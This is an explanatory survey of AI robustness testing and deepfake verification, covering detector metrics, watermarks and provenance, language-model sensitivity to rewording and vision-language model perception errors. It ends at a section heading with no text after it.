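# Evaluating the Robustness of Generative AI and Verifying the Authenticity of Digital Content

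## What is being tested, and how results are scored

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. Researchers in two fields study how far people can rely on these systems and their output. Those who study robustness test whether a system maintains its performance when its inputs change. This can happen when a user misspells a word, rephrases a question or uploads a compressed photo, or when someone alters an input on purpose to make the system fail. Researchers who study authenticity examine a finished file, such as a photo, video clip, voice recording or passage of text, to determine whether it is what it appears to be.

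Authenticity is rarely a yes-or-no question. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsroom that receives a recompressed video that several accounts have shared. A camera may have captured part of the scene, software may have generated another part, and someone may have replaced the soundtrack. The editors need to know which parts were altered, where this version came from and whether the people in it agreed to its use. A method that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

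The two fields belong together because a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that AI made or altered a piece of content, is also a machine-learning system with a robustness problem. Each new generator changes the data that detectors receive, and researchers call the gap between this data and the data a system learned from a distribution shift. In figures that Jia and colleagues compiled, the detector FatFormer scored 98.2% accuracy on ForenSynths, a test set of images from older generators, and 76.7% on GenImage, where most of the fakes come from newer ones. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that fakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built. Robustness researchers find the same problem in chatbots and image generators, where a high score on a clean test, one with tidy inputs much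 like the training data, tends to overstate how well the system will do in use.

### Language models, vision-language models and image generators

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. The network is a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on vast amounts of text, followed by further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Rewording a prompt can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same, because the calculation runs on tokens. An identical prompt can also yield different answers because of the randomness. Some testers therefore report pass^k,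 the chance that all of k tries are correct.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Usually, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts those lists into the form that a language model uses for tokens, and the model computes its answer from the picture and the question together. The encoding can lose fine detail. The model can also give an answer that fits the wording of the question, or is typical of similar scenes, but does not match the picture.

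A diffusion image generator is trained on real pictures to which random noise has been added, and its network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of a series of steps, with the user's prompt guiding each estimate. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it into full-size pixels at the end. Older generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce an image in a single pass, and some newer systems build one token by token. These designs leave different traces, which is one reason a detector that works on one generator can miss the output of another.

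Some AI systems are tested for robustness and also used to verify content. Researchers have used Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM, to detect synthetic video on a benchmark called AEGIS. Jia and colleagues report that extra training on the task raised one version's score from 0.43 to 0.82 (out of 1) on videos like those in the training set, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 on the benchmark's hard set.

### The word "deepfake"

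"Deepfake" combines "deep learning" (the training of many-layered neural networks) with "fake". The Wordorigins entry *deepfake* (2026) traces it to the screen name of a Reddit user who, in 2017, posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in place of the performers'. The journalist Samantha Cole wrote about him for Vice on 11 December 2017, and by 24 January 2018 she was using the word as a common noun. On 21 February 2018, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used it more broadly on the blog Lawfare, for any digital manipulation of sound, images or video that impersonates people or makes them appear to have done something.

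Academic usage of "deepfake" has stayed closer to the face swap. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, found a stated or implied definition in 659 of 826 peer-reviewed papers. Of those 659, 95.3% included the transfer of one identity onto another, and only 5.9% included wholly invented people. A language model sorted the papers, with manual review of 120 where its reasoning and output disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the imbalance is too large for sorting errors to explain.

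The EU's AI Act defines deepfakes much more broadly, covering AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented person qualifies but a dragon does not. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. Context still matters, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives ordinary film effects as an example of material unlikely to mislead its audience. Detection tests now include cloned voices and entire synthetic scenes, so the broad definition is more useful: a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely presents a person, object or event as real.

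### Four ways to check a file

Detection needs only the file. The program analyses traces that generation or editing may have left in the pixels, sound or wording, and returns a score. It is therefore the only method that can work when the people who made the content do not cooperate. The score is a probability, and it cannot establish who made the file or whether they had permission. A low score may only mean that the detector was not trained on output from that generator.

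A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually imperceptible to people, that software can read. Whoever runs the generator has to add it during generation or just afterwards, and anyone checking for it needs access to the matching detection software. People can run openly available models without the marking step, so a missing watermark does not show whether a file was AI-generated.

A signed record describes where a file came from and what happened to it. The main open standard is C2PA, whose records are publicly known as Content Credentials. Each file's record is called its manifest. This method works only if the maker uses a camera or program that writes and signs the manifest, and if the file keeps it. A screenshot of the file does not carry the manifest. The signature exposes later tampering, but a valid signature does not prove that the content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues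 (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a signature's value depends on how much the reader trusts the signer.

Fingerprinting identifies copies of a file without altering it. Software computes a short code from the content and stores it, then checks whether later files produce the same code. A "soft hash" still matches after small edits. Platforms use this to recognise known illegal images. The method can only identify content if the original was registered beforehand. Unrelated files can also produce matching codes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

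Combining these methods can partly offset their individual weaknesses. Young and colleagues favour pairing a signed manifest with a watermark that can be used to retrieve a stored copy of the manifest if the file loses its own. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they are not neutral about the standard. But the US standards institute NIST also holds that no single technique is sufficient, according to the summary in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026). Detection is still useful for files with no watermark or provenance record, including malicious content from open models.

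### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

Typos, dim light, resizing, compression and screenshots happen whether or not anyone wants a system to fail. Testers imitate them with perturbations, controlled changes to an input, and can weight these roughly as they occur in practice. Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal such as a watermark in this way:

D = Pr[software can recover the signal after change T, given that it could before]

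Here T is a change drawn at random from those that files undergo on a particular route. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives nine in ten of these changes. The figure applies only to that route, so a messaging app that compresses files more heavily would need its own figure.

An average error rate can hide a detector's failure on one source of files. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of files from each of four sources and on 50% of files from a fifth. Its average error across the five is 11.6%, but someone whose files all come from the fifth source faces an error rate of 50%. Jia and colleagues argue for judging a detector by the relevant environment where it performs worst, and routine handling alone can make a detector perform very poorly. On the RRDataset test, established detectors that rely on frequency patterns or reconstruction correctly identified between 0.1% and 46.3% of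 fakes after re-digitisation, in which a new device captures the image.

If one rare alteration defeats the system, an attacker will keep using it, so a good average over ordinary changes gives little assurance. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which sophisticated attacks reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In their own experiments, training a detector on attacked images cut the success rate of one class of attack from 41% to 2%. They expect this training to help against less sophisticated attackers.

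### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a number, often between 0 and 1. An operator chooses a threshold, and the program calls everything above it AI-made. Take ten items with these invented scores:

| Items | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Five fakes | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Five genuine items | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five fakes, a true positive rate (or recall) of 80%. It also flags one of the five genuine items, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but recall falls to 60%. Lowering it to 0.33 catches every fake but flags two genuine items. The operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but no threshold eliminates both.

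The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. A lower EER is better. In the example, that threshold is 0.5, where the detector misses 20% of the fakes and flags 20% of the genuine items, so the EER is 20%.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The ten items form 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine item, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them. The exceptions are the fake at 0.60, which scores below the genuine item at 0.70, and the fake at 0.35, which scores below the genuine items at 0.70 and 0.40. The ROC-AUC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

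A detector can have a good ROC-AUC and still be useless at its set threshold. If compression halved every score in the table, the items would stay in the same order and the ROC-AUC would still be 0.88, but the detector would flag nothing at the old threshold of 0.5. Jia and colleagues see a milder form of this in published results, where a detector still ranks images usefully after its threshold has stopped working. For similar reasons, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, since false alarms on authentic media are harmful in moderation.

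Plain accuracy, the share of all items that a detector gets right, can be high even if the detector cannot tell real from fake. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 79%.

### How often a flag is right

A moderator looking at a flagged upload wants to know how likely it is to be fake. Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate gives the answer alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among everything that the detector checks. If π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

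share of flags that are right = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This share is the detector's precision. Consider a detector that catches 90% of fakes and raises false alarms on 1% of genuine items. Among 10,000 uploads, of which 1 in 100 is fake, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine items. Only 90 of its 189 flags are right, about 48%. The same detector looks very different elsewhere:

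| Fakes per 10,000 uploads | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 9.2% |

When fakes are rare, most problems come from authentic content being wrongly flagged as fake. As fakes become common, a flag is nearly always right, but a clean result is much less reliable.

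The effect can reverse a ranking of real detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble that combines several. At a base rate of 1%, 57% of the single detector's flags would be right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper recommends that operators set thresholds from their own base rate.

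That advice is sound but hard to follow, because the base rate is usually a guess. *Fusion Under Component Failure* treats 1% as a plausible rate of synthetic images in a general stream of content. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. The two figures need not conflict, since widely viewed content is a small and unusual part of what people upload, and "fake" can include more than AI output. But an operator who used the wrong figure would badly misjudge how likely flagged content is to be fake.

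How an operator may act on a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jia and colleagues note that a score that justifies a closer look may be far too weak to support a public accusation. In live fraud, timing also matters. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose measuring the share of attacks that a defence stops before the victim complies and the share of legitimate calls that it lets through. A correct flag raised after the victim has sent money would not improve the first measure. They cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped by checking whether the impersonator knew something the real executive would know.

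## Language models under rewording and repetition

Researchers usually test a language model's robustness with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They change each question in a way that should leave its answer the same, run the model on both versions and compare the results. A wrong answer to the altered question counts as a robustness failure only if the correct answer hasn't changed.

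In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed details such as names and numbers in grade-school maths problems, so that the answer could change but the method of solution did not. They sometimes also added an irrelevant clause. Both kinds of change could considerably affect the accuracy of the models of that time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected the score. A model may favour a particular letter or a particular place in the list.

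### Typos, padding, added context and paraphrase

Most of the earlier studies used small open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it was possible that larger models no longer had the problem. Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families alongside two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Their main results are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

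They made four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, words split or run together, and the removal of small words such as "the".
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, swap words, rearrange sentences or reword the question freely.

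An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks as padding | Worst of three paraphrases |
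|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Typos hurt every model's performance, while paraphrases made little difference to any except GPT-5. One likely reason is that misspelled words break into unusual tokens, while fluent paraphrases consist of ordinary ones. Romanou and colleagues suggest another reason, that an AI-written paraphrase may tidy up a question and make it easier. By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, so the test questions were messier than most of what people type. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do.

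The paper's headline drop of up to about 21% is the 21.6-point fall for Llama 3.1 8B in the table. With quotation marks around the question, that model scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the model put its letter inside a required tag, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted replies rather than wrong choices. The other models lost less without worked examples in the prompt, but with them, Qwen3 8B fell by 27.3 points under the same padding.

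Programming tests show even more clearly that a model's score can collapse without its reasoning collapsing. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model had copied the broken spelling into its code, and a stray space in a variable name stops a program from running, which is still a failure for someone who needs working code.

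Because the changes affect models unequally, they can also reorder a leaderboard. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbours is enough to count. Line breaks disrupted the ranking more than extra spaces around punctuation did, scoring 0.63 against 0.91 on a scale where 1.0 means an identical ranking. A lead of a point or two on one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

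### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, over every question (or item) and every wording of it. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the items' average scores, and it is large when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. V_prompt is the variance within each item, averaged over the items. It is large when the same item goes from right to wrong as its wording changes. The brittleness score is the share that comes from wording:

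brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

Suppose that a model answers two items under four wordings each. It gets one item right every time and the other right twice.

- The items' average scores are 1 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.75. V_item is (0.25² + 0.25²) / 2 = 0.0625.
- The variance within the stable item is 0, and within the unstable item it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. V_prompt is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125.
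- Brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or about 0.67.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models.

Brittleness measures the share of variance that wording accounts for, not the share of answers that change. If a model gets 99 of 100 items right under all four wordings and the last one right under two, its brittleness is about 0.50, although only one item is unstable. High brittleness on an easy benchmark may simply mean that few other errors are left. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU and GPQA, where wording accounts for over half of the variance. They also ran each wording only once, so any random variation between runs counts as brittleness. A harsher set of changes would raise every model's brittleness.

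### Why the estimates differ so much

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Averaged across models and benchmarks, the share of problems a model got right under at least one wording was 74.7 points higher than the share it got right under every wording. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It got 99.2% of the problems right under at least one wording and 38.2% right under all of them.

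Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, found that average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points when they paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Results on individual questions changed more. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and when they took its most frequent result across the paraphrases of each question. But 23.1% of the questions changed category between right, wrong and not attempted. Based on the flip rates in the paper, about 5.7% of all questions went from right to not right and about 5.7% went the other way, so the overall score stayed the same. The remaining changes, about half, were between a wrong answer and no answer.

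So an average can hide instability, while a best-to-worst gap picks up every instance of it. This difference in measures explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Both papers include the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, and their results differ even on the same measure:

| GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K | Thakur and colleagues | Faghih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 94.8% | 94.0% |
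| Right under at least one wording | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Right under every wording | 38.0% | 66.9% or 86.7% (the paper gives both) |
| Average rewordings per question | about 20, over all benchmarks | about 8 |
| Human check of the rewordings | none | about 1,250 pairs, over all benchmarks |

Each additional rewording gives a model another chance to fail. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, 66% of right answers would stay right through eight rewordings and only 36% through twenty. Thakur and colleagues' data show the same tendency. With five sampled rewordings per problem, they found 74% of the unstable problems they had found with the full set, and with one they found far fewer.

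Thakur and colleagues also used stranger rewordings than Faghih and colleagues, who asked for ordinary changes of structure or tone. Some versions were in the style of a computer program, some were for a farmer or a detective, and some broke a problem into a series of smaller questions. Breaking up the problem overturned 48.9% of right answers, compared with 11.7% for adding white space.

Some of these rewordings may not have been fair questions. In the paper's opening example, the original problem gives the third of four books as 5 mm thinner than the second. In the reworded version, which the paper prints in shortened form, the question is how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which the paper counts as an error. If the full version also leaves out the figure, Phi-4 was right. An AI model had approved the rewording, and no person checked that model's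 decisions. When Thakur and colleagues used other AI models to write, check and grade, the share of problems that went from right to wrong under at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. Another warning sign is that Qwen3 8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K questions in Thakur and colleagues' test and 93.2% in Faghih and colleagues' test. Such a large gap on unaltered questions suggests a difference in set-up, such as how the programs prompted the model or read its answers.

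Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases are more trustworthy, but not perfect. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92% of pairs for GSM8K and up to 98% for other benchmarks. A stricter check with a second AI judge barely changed the results for weaker models, but for GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the share of GSM8K questions whose result changed when reworded from 2.7% to 1.4%. Strong models make few errors on GSM8K, so a few bad paraphrases can account for much of their apparent instability.

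The 74.7-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of rephrasing a question once. It reflects how rarely these models answer every one of many rewordings correctly, when some rewordings are odd and some are probably faulty. The smaller figures are closer to ordinary use, though a stable average is little evidence about any particular answer.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose many more right answers than they gain. This gap arises partly because a model that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points. The pattern reverses when losses are measured as a share of each model's original right answers. On GSM8K, Phi-4 lost 59% of its right answers under at least one rewording, while the much weaker Mistral 7B lost 94%. This fits Faghih and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen models were more consistent.

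### Asking the same question again

The studies of wording collected one answer per version, and most runs used settings that largely remove randomness. In everyday use the randomness stays on. Two measures, pass^k and its counterpart pass@k, describe its effect from opposite ends. If a model answers a question n times and is right c times, then for a random draw of k of those answers

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

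pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right, whereas pass^k requires all of them to be. With five right answers out of six, pass@4 is 100%, because any four answers include a right one. Pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as code with a test to run. Pass^k suits a task that has to work each time without supervision.

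In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied both measures to simple questions. They began with social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models and sorted such mistakes into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reordering letters. They then wrote new questions, called seeds. Each seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. For each seed, they wrote four variants that kept the same logic but changed details such as names or layout. The correct answer could change, as in *GSM-Symbolic*. Every variant also had to make at least one model fail.

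This produced 315 complete families of questions. Four people then tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the seed, and another 115 after an audit for unclear questions, wrong answers and similar faults. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family. The final test has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in total, and 316 of the questions include an image.

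The researchers ran 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic six times on every question, without tools, and an AI model graded the answers. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. The table shows six of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort.

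| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on one try become large over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try (first column) and by 29.4 points over 16 (last column).

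The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail at everyday requests. They also do not show that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time on the seed questions that remained in the test, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and the researchers did not ask them to repeat a question or answer its variants.

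### Where the failures fall

The top five models are right on about 97% of single tries. If tries were independent, the models would get all 16 tries at a question right 0.97^16 = 61% of the time. They actually average 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of questions that they repeatedly get wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model repeating its errors, getting nearly the same 2% of questions wrong each time. It is right on 97.8% of single tries, and given four tries it answers 97.9% of questions correctly at least once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, and its score rises from 68.7% on single tries to 83.6% when it needs only one correct answer in four. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it answered correctly on only some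 tries.

Failures cluster around individual questions much more than around skills. If failures on a family's four questions were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4% on the family measure, close to its actual 80.5%. Several models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it were wrong. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers.

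This weakens one of Kelly and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models get at least one of the 16 tries right in nearly every family. But a right answer to one question does not show that the model could have answered a different question in the same family. When a model fails the same question six times out of six, inability explains the failures at least as well as inconsistency does. The distinction matters in practice because repeating a question and taking the most common answer can reduce random errors, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

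### What more reasoning fixes

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and users or developers can often set how much of this reasoning they do. On *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning effort helped greatly with tasks that have a procedure to follow. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. Its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Misread images account for about three-quarters of all the wrong answers in the study. More effort does not always help. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at its lowest setting and 85.8% at its highest, a difference well within chance, although the highest setting used about 12 times as many reasoning tokens.

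Reasoning offers less protection against messy wording. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Step-by-step reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but the altered wording still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

Whether extended reasoning helps models handle paraphrases depends on the kind of question. Faghih and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models with and without it. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised the share of questions that the 32B model got right under every paraphrase from 44.1% to 69.8%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short and often obscure facts, reasoning raised the share of questions whose result changed under paraphrase from 15.0% to 20.5% for the same model, and three of the other five models also became less consistent. This is probably because reasoning can correct a misunderstanding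 or a calculation error but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question themselves before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more right answers, several of them mostly because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong, so a smaller share of the answers it gave were right. GPT-4.1 had a small but real gain, from 39.4% to 41.8% right, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

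## Vision-language models and what they misread in images

Extra reasoning did little to prevent the perception errors that dominated *Humanity's First Exam*. One likely reason is that a VLM can lose some of the information in a picture before it starts answering. Another is that the model's expectations can outweigh what the picture shows.

### From pixels to an answer

In the models that *RECAP* (2026) covers, a VLM's image encoder turns a grid of patches, typically 14 by 14, into lists of numbers, one per patch. The encoder adjusts each list to reflect the other patches, so the numbers for a patch of fur can indicate that the fur belongs to a dog. The connecting layer, or connector, then projects the lists into visual tokens for the language model.

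Vision-language models lose image detail when they have too few visual tokens. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of visual tokens for Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 1,280 to 16, and its accuracy on two-option questions fell from 88% to 76%. Many questions need only the general scene, but a model with so few tokens is unlikely to make out a small sign or a distant face.

The connector can lose information too. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar numbers, before and after projection, and found that they differed by 40% to 60%. The areas of an image that lost the most information reliably predicted which questions a model would struggle with.

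### Expectation against evidence

Even when the visual evidence reaches the language model, the answer may not reflect it. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of AI-generated images. One image in each pair shows an ordinary subject, such as a cat with one tail. The other differs only in having the wrong number of tails, legs or other parts. The researchers asked 16 VLMs to count the parts, with reasoning switched off in the main test.

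The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People, who saw each image for a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models got an altered image wrong, they gave the usual number of parts 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, so a model can do well on ordinary images by recognising the animal without counting. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

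Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models have the evidence but underuse it. Attention is the weight that determines how much a token affects the answer, and Qwen3-VL 8B gave the relevant patches 35.2% more of it when it answered correctly. Raising this weight improved the accuracy of 14 open-weight models by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Warning that counts might be unrealistic added 4.3 points, and reasoning added 3.8 in the four models tested. These gains support the argument but close only a small part of a 42-point gap. Accuracy on altered images also fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more, so counting itself is part of the problem.

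### Separating seeing from guessing

*CounterCount* exposes guessing by swapping the picture while keeping the question. A simpler control is to remove the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, define

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Nine open-weight models had an average visual gain of 46.7 points on MMBench, a broad test of perception, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions in many subjects. A score on MMMU-Pro is therefore a much weaker measure of how well these models use images.

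In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks without telling the models. They report that four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing, and random guesses get half of all yes/no questions right. The paper's question counts for three of the benchmarks give lower figures, from 47% to 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model with images, kept the smallest share of its accuracy on all three.

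Even so, some benchmarks barely test vision. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it received no X-rays, it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options.

They propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions and cut GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%. The method removes too many questions. With five options per question, three random guessers would between them get 49% of the questions right, and the method would delete all of those. Questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer are also overrepresented among those that remain, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from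 guessing. It is better to write questions that need the image and then confirm this by testing models without it.

### Absent objects and misleading words

Object hallucination occurs when a VLM mentions an object that is not in the image. Early tests looked for such objects in captions. POPE, a 2023 benchmark, instead introduced yes/no questions about whether a particular object is present. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes POPE's random, popular and adversarial settings, which test whether a model answers yes because an object is common or often appears alongside the others in the scene.

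Yes/no questions have their own weakness because VLMs tend to say yes. If half the correct answers are yes, a model that always says yes has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions for this reason. Newer tests also cover false attributes and false relations between objects, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

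In the most extreme case, a model describes an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without attaching them. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing medical images, its answers often included urgent conditions such as melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

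*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages a model from describing a likely image instead. Because people tend to publish noteworthy images, the image the model describes is an unusual one.

A VLM can misread written words because its language model may replace them with more probable ones. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a burst-shaped speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto". Four leading models each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries.

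A sign or caption can also distract a model from the rest of the scene. Saxena and colleagues included text overlays among their image changes. Even at full strength, the overlays lowered average MMBench accuracy by less than turning the image upside down did, which lowered it by 10.3 points. A false label would probably be a harder test than an unrelated overlay, because it gives the language model a wrong answer to repeat.

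### Counting, colour and direction

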